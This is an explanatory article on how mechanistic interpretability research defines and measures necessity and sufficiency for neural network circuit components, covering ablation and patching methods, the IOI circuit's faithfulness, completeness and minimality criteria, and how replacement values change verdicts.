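# How necessity and sufficiency are defined for components of neural network circuits

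## What does it mean to call part of a neural network necessary or sufficient?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field alter parts of a network, observe the effect on its behavior, and often describe the results with two terms from logic. They call a part *necessary* for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and *sufficient* if the behavior occurs when only that part is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines both terms in much the same way.

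Short definitions of necessity and sufficiency leave a lot open. Removing a part of a network means overwriting its outputs with other numbers, and whether the part counts as necessary or sufficient can depend on which numbers are used. A network can also perform a behavior to varying degrees, and some networks contain parts that can substitute for each other. Three bodies of research have tried to make the terms exact. Ablation experiments overwrite parts and measure how much the behavior degrades, causal abstraction checks a network against a simpler model of what it computes, and formal verification proves statements about every input in some range. The resulting definitions sometimes classify the same part of a network differently.

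### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token's position. These running vectors make up the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. Write hₖ for the stream after layer k, Aₖ for the summed output of that layer's heads and Mₖ for its MLP block. Then, apart from a rescaling step,

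hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Aₖ(hₖ₋₁) + Mₖ(h′ₖ), where h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Aₖ(hₖ₋₁).

The final stream is the sum of the input vectors h₀ and everything the heads and MLP blocks in every layer have added. The model converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Because the contributions are added together, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore treat the model as a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output can contribute to another's input. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. The models they compare have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single MLP neurons.

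A component can be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or an edge between two of these, depending on the study. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose is responsible for a behavior, and its complement is the rest of the network.

### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model's task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One can solve it by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one that remains.

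Researchers measure how well a model does this with a behavioral metric, a number they compute from the model's output. Wang and colleagues mostly use the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the model assigns the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

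Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a group that they call name movers copies the remaining name to the output. They found these heads by intervention: they set a component's activation (the numbers it puts out on a given input) to a value it would not otherwise have taken, and let the later layers compute onward from there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of such an intervention as

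IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is the metric, x the input, z₁ the component's natural value and z₂ the substitute. When the researcher picks z₂ to wipe out the component's contribution, the intervention is an ablation. Ablation also gives a meaning to "what the circuit does alone". Wang and colleagues ablate the heads outside the circuit and take the logits that come out.

### The logical meaning and the experimental one

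In logic the two words are stricter, because neither kind of condition allows exceptions. The standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* presents it, defines them using conditional statements. If the statement "if I opened the door, I used the key" is true, then using the key is a necessary condition of opening the door, and opening the door is a sufficient condition of having used the key. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, gives the example of a bachelor. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since a bachelor must also be an adult man.

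On this reading, "head H is necessary for IOI" would mean that GPT-2 small never gets the name right unless H works normally. An ablation shows only how much the average logit difference fell when a particular substitute replaced H's output on a particular set of sentences. The difference may have fallen without the model getting many more sentences wrong, and another substitute might have reduced it less.

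Ablating almost any component does some harm because it reduces the network's capacity. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of components with the same size and mix of types as the circuit, and count only the damage beyond what this causes as evidence of necessity. An ablation that does no harm doesn't prove that a component is unnecessary either, because a backup head may have taken over its function.

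An experiment on one component is even less able to establish logical sufficiency. No head guarantees the right name regardless of what the rest of the network does, because the network can't produce an answer without the final conversion to logits. Lindsay makes the same point about a brainstem structure that neuroscientists have described as sufficient for the cries of mice. A mouse also needs lungs and working vocal cords to cry. The conditions are sufficient only together, and Lindsay writes that modern neuroscientists almost never know the full set.

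### An older dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists used the words this way decades before anyone applied them to language models. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss proposed defining a command neuron as one that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a behavior. The experimenter establishes necessity by showing that the stimulus no longer elicits the response once the neuron is removed, and sufficiency by showing that firing the neuron in its normal pattern produces the complete response. According to a 2018 editorial in Nature, the phrase "necessary and sufficient" appeared in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience.

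Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objected that such results hold only relative to the experiment's conditions, that redundancy can mislead, and that switching a behavior on and off does not explain it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, recommended saying "indispensable and inducing" instead or, preferably, stating each experiment's limits in full. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that biologists use the words as shorthand for the results of removing or adding a function, not as definitions. They granted that a result about a population of neurons need not hold for any single neuron in it, and that a gene necessary in one experiment may be dispensable under other conditions.

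Their defense works as long as everyone knows which experiment the shorthand stands for. In interpretability that convention is less settled.

### Clean and corrupted runs

Many interpretability experiments compare two runs of one model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher chooses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a chosen way. For the sentence about the store, a corrupted version might have Mary giving the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations.

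In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt but overwrites some activations with their values from the corrupted run. If the behavior breaks, Heimersheim and Nanda call those activations necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but overwrites some activations with their values from the clean run. If the clean behavior returns, they call those activations sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, as they show with a toy circuit in which component C depends on components A and B, both of which are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

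| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C turns off, so A counts as necessary | C stays off, so A does not count as sufficient |
| C = A OR B | C stays on, so A does not count as necessary | C turns on, so A counts as sufficient |

Denoising a component also differs from running it alone, although both are called tests of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream, so copying it into the corrupted run is enough to restore the answer. If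 the researcher instead ablated everything except the neuron and let it compute its own activation, it would lack the input it needs to produce the answer. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the behavior occurring when only the component is active, but they test for it by denoising, and the neuron in this example would pass that test without meeting the definition.

Authors disagree about which word goes with which procedure. *reward-lens* (2026), on a software library for studying reward models (networks that score another model's answers), follows Heimersheim and Nanda and labels noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, instead says that noising, or patching corrupted activations into a clean run, reveals *sufficient* components. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*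 (2026) endorses the Heimersheim and Nanda labels but also describes a set of components as sufficient when intervening on it is enough to shift the model's output. By that standard, a noising experiment that shifts the output demonstrates sufficiency, though it is usually taken as evidence of necessity.

### What a claim must fix

A claim that part of a network is necessary or sufficient can be true or false only if it is about as specific as the following example. With the MLP blocks untouched, these 26 heads of GPT-2 small keep the mean logit difference on IOI sentences above 3 when every other head's output is replaced with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Such a claim involves six choices.

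- The set of components. A group can pass a test that each of its members fails, which is why Kupfermann and Weiss allowed for "command systems" of several neurons. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated nervous systems constrained by wiring maps, treats sufficiency as a property of sets from the start. In its walking simulator a circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient, and no subset formed by deleting one or two of them was.

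- The behavior and the threshold. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name to the wrong one, yet it gives the right name a mean probability of only 49%, so how well it "does" IOI depends on the metric. The cutoff matters as much. In the 148-neuron circuit three interneurons are individually necessary at the published tolerance, while a fourth improves the match to the original behavior without being essential. A stricter tolerance might well make the fourth necessary too.

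- The inputs. Noising and denoising detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt exchanges "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence. The right answer is now "John", but it stands where "Mary" stood before, and a head that tracks only the position of the answer behaves identically in both runs. Noising that head changes nothing. If only the giver's name changes, the position of the answer moves and the same head can matter. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results say nothing about behavior outside the chosen prompts.

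- The replacement value. Wang and colleagues use averages; others use zeros or the activation from another input, and the choice can reverse a verdict.

- What else stays fixed. Wang and colleagues never intervene on MLP blocks in their main experiments, so their 26 heads do the task with the help of every MLP block in the model. When they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. *ApproxBrain* reports an extreme case, a model in which the untouched input and output interface reproduces most of the response, so that a nearly empty circuit counts as sufficient. It also matters whether the rest of the system may adjust. In zebra finches, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount, suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, whereas birds with a permanent lesion there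 recover. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes this a formal requirement: whether the output would have been different without a component has no answer until a model of the system specifies what is held fixed.

- The whole network or a subcircuit. In the OR circuit above, A is unnecessary as long as B is working. In the subcircuit that contains only A and C, with B ablated, A is necessary.

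## How do ablation studies turn the two words into measurements?

A researcher can run four experiments by intervening on either a circuit or its complement, the rest of the network. In the clean run, the researcher can ablate either part. In the corrupted run, the researcher can restore either part to its clean activations.

| Experiment | What a good circuit should show | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
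| Ablate the circuit in the clean run | The behavior disappears | The circuit is necessary |
| Ablate the complement in the clean run | The behavior survives | The circuit is sufficient |
| Restore the circuit in the corrupted run | The behavior returns | The circuit is sufficient |
| Restore the complement in the corrupted run | The behavior stays away | The circuit is necessary |

A commenter on *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the experiments this way. Another LessWrong post, *comparing across possible worlds*, uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for experiments on the circuit itself. It calls the experiments on its complement "independence" (ablate the complement) and "completeness" (restore the complement). In the post's toy network, several candidate circuits scored perfectly on necessity and sufficiency, and only the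 experiments on the complement singled out one of them. Those experiments still could not distinguish between versions of that circuit with the same nodes but different edges.

Two experiments that both test whether a component is necessary can disagree. In the "Nobel Peace" example, ablating the early head removes the input that activates the later neuron, and the model no longer predicts "Prize", so the head counts as necessary. In the second experiment, everything except the head is restored in a corrupted run. The model predicts "Prize" again because the restored neuron keeps its clean activation, so the head counts as unnecessary.

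The scores in common use come mostly from the two ablation experiments. Barez and colleagues turn them into a pair. With m for the behavioral metric, S for a set of components and E for the average over prompts,

Necessity(S) = 1 − E[m with S ablated] / E[m with nothing ablated]

Sufficiency(S) = E[m with the complement of S ablated] / E[m with nothing ablated].

Neither score determines the other, just as noising and denoising gave opposite verdicts on A in the AND and OR circuits.

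Trained models can show the same split. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examines a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the model, the circuit alone never ranked the right sport first, but ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance. The circuit's discoverers had instead replaced activations with averages when they tested it, and they were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact. For that purpose, the effect of ablating the circuit matters more than how the circuit performs alone.

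### Three criteria from the IOI study

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for their IOI circuit. M is the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit C are ablated. M \ K is the model with the set K ablated, and C \ K is the circuit without K.

Their first criterion, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Faithfulness tests sufficiency, but it can't show what a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical and separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful even though the model also uses C₂.

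To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues added completeness:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C.

A complete circuit should behave like the model both when the two are intact and when the same set of components, K, is removed from each. In the example, if K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds. The gap is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

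The entire network passes both criteria trivially, since setting C = M makes every gap zero. The third criterion, minimality, is there to keep out components that do nothing:

for every component v in C, some K ⊆ C \ {v} should make |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large.

The choice of K matters when C₁ and C₂ are redundant. Removing a component of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact, but once K = C₂ is removed, removing any component of C₁ breaks the behavior. The combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ is therefore minimal. This is a weak kind of necessity, because v only has to matter after some other part has been removed. Work in formal verification uses stricter kinds.

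Testing completeness fully would require trying all of the about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and sets that a greedy search built to maximize the gap. The first two methods produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Since the definition covers every K, the circuit is not complete, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests. On minimality, every component scored at least 1% of the original logit difference for some K, which is a low threshold.

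They also compared their circuit with a cruder one that lacks the backup name movers and the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. The cruder circuit is more faithful than theirs, with a gap of only 0.1. It was less complete when they knocked out random subsets and whole classes of heads, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

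A gap of 0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the whole effect is. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the behavior scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. If GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names is zero when everything is ablated, the IOI circuit's ratio is 3.10 / 3.56, again 0.87.

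The baseline matters more for other metrics. In the sports task, a model with everything replaced by averages still picks the right sport 33% of the time, because there are only three to choose from. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency formula has no baseline, so it would give this empty circuit a score of at least 0.33, while the normalized ratio gives it 0.

The ratio can also exceed 1. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may prefer the right name more strongly than the full model does, and whether this counts in its favor depends on what the researcher wants to know. Mueller and colleagues point out that "faithfulness" had been serving two purposes. Some researchers look for components that help the model do a task, and for them a higher ratio is better. Others want every component that affects the result, including those that hurt it, and for them the ideal is exactly 1. The benchmark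 has a separate metric for each:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where Cₖ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the model's edges. The first is the integrated circuit performance ratio and the second the integrated circuit-model distance. They score a method across circuits of many sizes, so no single cutoff decides which method comes out ahead.

The order of averaging is a less obvious choice that can change the faithfulness score a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.4, while averaging the two per-prompt ratios gives 2. Wang and colleagues divided averages to get their 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* argues that averaging the ratios is more natural and reports a substantially different result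 for the IOI circuit.

The other choice is what to ablate. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between the 26 heads in their circuit, but they tested the circuit by ablating the heads outside it, which left every connection among the 26 in place. According to the same post, also ablating the connections that aren't part of the circuit raises the recovered logit difference to nearly 150%.

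In other cases the looser test overstates how well the circuit performs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The prompt contains five words followed by a target word and later repeats the five words, and the model has to output the target. The paper scored each circuit with only its selected edges intact, and again with every outgoing edge intact for any component that had at least one selected edge. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim that the selected edges are sufficient can therefore depend heavily on edges that were not selected.

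### Two meanings of completeness

In later work "completeness" often means something else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablate the circuit itself and see how much of the behavior remains. Writing C̄ for the complement, they define

Completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness tests necessity, because a score of 0 means the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B come close to both scores on a task of choosing verbs that agree with their subjects ("The secretaries near the cars have").

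The newer pair of scores covers only the two extreme choices of K in Wang and colleagues' definition. If K is the whole circuit, the gap becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, which is the absolute value of the numerator in Arora and colleagues' formula. If K is empty, the gap is the one for faithfulness.

A circuit can have ideal faithfulness and completeness scores and still fail to match the model when some of its components are ablated in both. Suppose a behavior needs A together with either B₁ or B₂, and the proposed circuit is {A, B₁}. The circuit performs the behavior alone, and B₂ can't perform it without A, so faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, the ideal scores. But if B₁ is ablated in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still performs the behavior using B₂. The circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition because it lacks the backup, B₂. Niels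 and Iván, who analyze a similar case on LessWrong, regard requiring a circuit to include every backup as a design decision with arguments on both sides.

Makou and colleagues also use "completeness" for the test that removes the circuit, but their scale runs in the opposite direction from Arora and colleagues' scale. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to one correct answer in 225 for the other six. Those six have a completeness of 0.998, which is nearly perfect on this scale but on Arora and colleagues' scale would mean that removing the circuit had changed almost nothing. Both papers cite Wang and colleagues for their metrics. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behavior that the identified components account for. One of their measures is the fraction of prompts on which intervening on the components has more than a minimum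 effect.

A circuit that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from the same kind of data share on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. Each one retains at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing either leaves almost none. An edge in only one of the circuits can't be necessary for that level of accuracy, even though removing the whole circuit it belongs to eliminates almost all accuracy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that researchers often present patching results as the discovery of *the* mechanism for a behavior. Showing that a mechanism is unique requires separate evidence that rules out the alternatives.

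### The constant-nodes counterexample

Niels and Iván's main objection is that Wang and colleagues' formulas can give the wrong result even when computed for every K. Their example is a network whose output node adds three numbers. Node A does the task perfectly by itself. A second node always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1, so their outputs cancel. Ablation sets a node's output to zero, so ablating only one of these two constant nodes shifts the sum by one and makes the answer wrong.

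| Circuit C | F(C) | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A, −1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| {A, +1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| {−1, +1} | 0 | No | No | No |

The full set {A, −1, +1} is faithful and complete because it is the whole network. It is also minimal because removing any one node takes F from 1 to 0. But {A} also passes all three tests. The two constants are useless as a pair, and the minimality criterion does not detect this because it removes one component at a time.

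The circuit {A, −1} isn't faithful, and since faithfulness is the case of completeness where K is empty, it isn't complete either. Removing −1 leaves {A}, which is complete. This differs from ordinary English, where an incomplete thing lacks something. The node −1 even passes the minimality test in {A, −1}, because removing it changes F by a full point and the formula takes the absolute value, so an improvement counts as much as a loss.

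Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the researcher merges −1 and +1 into a single node O, the set {A, O} is not minimal, because removing O never changes anything. Splitting a useless node in two can therefore make a circuit pass a minimality test it would otherwise fail.

As a repair, Niels and Iván suggest scoring minimality for every subset of the circuit instead of every single node. In Wang and colleagues' notation this could read:

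for every non-empty V ⊆ C, some K ⊆ C \ V should make |F(C \ (K ∪ V)) − F(C \ K)| large.

With V = {−1, +1}, the difference is zero for every K, so {A, −1, +1} correctly fails. {A} still passes, and so does the redundant circuit C₁ ∪ C₂. The repaired criterion requires more computation, however. For 26 heads, it involves about 2.5 trillion combinations of V and K, compared with about 870 million combinations of v and K for the original.

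The repair keeps the absolute value. Counting only losses of performance would prevent a component from qualifying by harming performance. It would also tend to exclude the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues include because the model uses them. The same disagreement about what a circuit is for led Mueller and colleagues to split faithfulness into two measures.

How much the example matters in practice depends partly on the replacement value. A node that never varies equals its own average, so replacing it with that average changes nothing and the problem disappears. The problem returns if the two nodes vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel. A commenter under the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a similar problem in large networks, where a search that may ablate many nodes at once can pick important ones whose removals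 offset each other, and so get almost any result from a very small circuit. The commenter recommends ablating stochastically instead of completely. If the commenter is right, a high faithfulness score is least trustworthy for circuits that an algorithm found by maximizing that score.

### Claiming both words from one score

Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient, but the usual faithfulness formulas measure only sufficiency. In the model with two redundant chains, C₁ has a perfect faithfulness score even though removing it doesn't change the behavior.

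*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) conflates necessity and sufficiency. The study looks for MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B that take part in calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. It introduces a normalized faithfulness score to evaluate whether a circuit is "both necessary and sufficient". As defined, the score is measured with the neurons outside the circuit ablated, which tests only sufficiency. The claim of necessity would have had no support if the study had stopped there.

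Their results section goes further than the definition. In a keep-only experiment, they ablated the late-layer neurons outside the shared set. For addition and subtraction, the score approached the full model's when they kept roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. In a knockout experiment, they ablated the shared neurons instead, and the score fell quickly, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The claim of necessity rests on the knockout experiment, although both experiments use the same metric.

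That metric is zero for a model with all attention heads and MLP neurons ablated, but the keep-only experiment leaves attention and all layers before layer 16 intact. A circuit containing no neurons could therefore score above zero. The random sets partly control for this, since they are tested with the same parts intact and still score lower. The experiments support a claim about the late MLP layers when the rest of the model is intact, and Naganna and colleagues state it that way in their abstract. In their conclusion, they omit this restriction and call the neurons necessary and sufficient "for correct computation".

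Other recent papers report the two tests separately. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits, treats high faithfulness as a possible artifact of the agents' reward. It counts a circuit as necessary only if ablating it from the full model makes the behavior collapse. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same kind of test "comprehensiveness" and applies it gradually, ablating the most important edges first. The sufficient circuits were often large, but ablating just the 20 top-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, which included GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. Ablating a whole circuit at once would probably have destroyed the behavior too, but it would not have shown that removing so few of its edges was enough.

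## How does the choice of replacement value change the verdict?

Suppose a component outputs 6 on half of a model's inputs and 4 on the other half. The model's margin for the first of two answers is the component's output minus 5. The model correctly gives the first answer when the output is 6 (margin +1) and the second when it is 4 (margin −1). Let c(x) be the component's output on input x, and take an input where c(x) = 6.

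| Method | Replacement for c(x) | New margin | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 | Does the model need the component's output at all? |
| Mean ablation | E[c(X′)] = 5 | 0 | Does it need the output to vary across inputs? |
| Resample ablation | c(X′), which is 6 or 4 | +1 or −1, on average 0 | Does it need the output to come from this input? |
| Gaussian noise | c(x) + ε | +1 on average | How much error in the output can it tolerate? |
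| Optimal ablation | a*, the least harmful constant, here 5 | 0 | How well can it do if the output says nothing about the input? |
| Counterfactual patch | c(x*) = 4 | −1 | Does the output carry the information that separates the two answers? |

Here X′ is a random input from a dataset, ε is random noise with an average of zero, and x* is a matched input for which the other answer is correct.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between the first two rows by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation from it, c(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a second component outputs 6 on every input and the margin is again its output minus 5, zero ablation takes the margin from +1 to −5, so the component looks necessary. Mean ablation, resampling and the counterfactual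 patch all put the same 6 back, so it looks unnecessary. The model depends on the 6 even though it contains no information about the input.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. When the first component is set to zero, the model gives the second answer on every input and is right half the time. With counterfactual patches, it is always wrong. Patching therefore lowers accuracy more, but zero ablation moves the margin three times as far on inputs where the output is 6.

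A more disruptive replacement value usually makes the circuit look more necessary when researchers ablate the circuit itself, and less sufficient when they ablate its complement, the rest of the network.

### Objections to each method

Zero is often far from any value a component produces. In the example, the output never falls below 4. Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model. The later layers never received such an abnormal value in training, so performance may drop because of how they respond to it rather than because information was lost.

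The mean can also be a value that the component never produces on real inputs. Suppose a component represents the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The mean of the seven points is the center of the circle, which doesn't stand for any day. If a later component computes the squared distance from the center, the result is 1 on every real input but 0 under mean ablation. So mean ablation can change a quantity that never varies on real inputs. Resampling always uses one of the seven points, so the squared distance stays at 1.

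*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists similar objections from earlier work but uses mean ablation anyway. Mean ablation is a weaker version of a stricter test that was much harder to satisfy in the paper's early results, and the paper treats what is lost by using only the mean as acceptable. It also reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than patching. One likely reason is that a patch from a matched prompt preserves everything the two prompts have in common, so a circuit can pass without the components that compute this shared information.

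Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but a single draw pushes the model toward whatever answer fits the other input. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes mean ablation and resampling as approximations to E[f(x, y)] that take less computation, where f(x, y) is the output when the circuit runs on x and the rest of the model has the activations y. E[f(x, y)] is the average result over all the values that y could take. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), and resampling computes f(x, y) for one y. All three agree on average in the 6-or-4 example because the margin is a linear function of the component's output, but they don't agree in the circle example.

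Counterfactual patches have the strongest bias toward one wrong answer, because the replacement value comes from an input the researcher chose for its different answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that matched prompts take ingenuity to construct and may not exist for some behaviors. The patch also depends on the original input, so it may give the model helpful information about that input.

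With Gaussian noise, the result depends on the noise's standard deviation. In the example, a standard deviation of 1 flips the answer about 16% of the time, and a standard deviation of 5 flips it about 42% of the time. Some researchers instead add the noise to the token embeddings and run the model on them to get the corrupted activations.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions often produce activations outside a network's natural distribution. Some of these are harmless and others are not, depending on how the network responds in that region. The software library *reward-lens* tries to catch the harmful ones. It fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to a component's normal activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a,

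D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

It flags any activation with D above 2 and counts that activation as harmful if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference.

This check has serious gaps. The mean always has a distance of 0, so the check can never flag mean ablation. For the days of the week, the seven real points each have a distance of 1.41, so the check treats the meaningless center as more natural than any of them. The threshold also ignores the number of dimensions. A typical draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 8, so for an attention head of that size the check would flag almost every normal activation. Finally, a large effect can't show that a patch is misleading, because patching a necessary component also has a large effect.

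### How far published scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much these choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two matched in every respect. They then retested three published circuits.

The published score of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from replacing activations with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues instead used activations from single prompts of this kind, the score was systematically lower. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant when they ablated edges instead of heads. Some combinations of replacement value, component type and token position gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

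The score under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts in the average. They hypothesize that an average over a few prompts is noisy and still points toward particular wrong names, whereas an average over many prompts only removes information. Averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling, so adding prompts gradually moves the test from resampling to mean ablation.

The second circuit completes argument names in Python documentation. When its discoverers resampled the heads outside it, the circuit got 58% of prompts right, compared with 56% for the full model. In tests that ablated edges instead of heads, the circuit did much better with means than with resampled activations. If the discoverers had run either of those edge tests, they might have trusted their circuit more or less than they did.

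The sports circuit from the previous section shows the bias toward a corrupted answer most clearly. Replacing every activation in the model with its mean reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing each with its value on another prompt reduced it to 0%. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so these were counterfactual patches, as the table defines them, and they steered the model to a specific wrong answer. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that the circuit's contribution is negative.

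Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues also used two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The edge counts as necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but as unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

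An earlier study defined the correct circuits for both programs by zero ablation but tested search algorithms that used resampling, and the algorithms seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and made all three algorithms ablate edges. The algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to avoid an arbitrary choice of replacement value by asking what the model's best possible performance would be without the component. They require the replacement to be independent of the input, and call this total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this requirement, but counterfactual patches and added noise don't, because the replacement still depends on the input.

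A replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. All total ablations delete everything the component conveys about the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. To keep spoofing as low as possible, Li and Janson choose the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; c = a), M(X))],

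where M(X; c = a) is the model's output with the component set to a, and the loss L measures how far this is from the model's normal output.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of the expected losses of the constants it might take, and an average can't be below its smallest term. In the 6-or-4 example, with the squared error of the margin as the loss, the expected loss is 26 under zero ablation, 2 under resampling and 1 with the constant 5. By Li and Janson's reasoning, 25 of the 26 points of damage under zero ablation come from spoofing.

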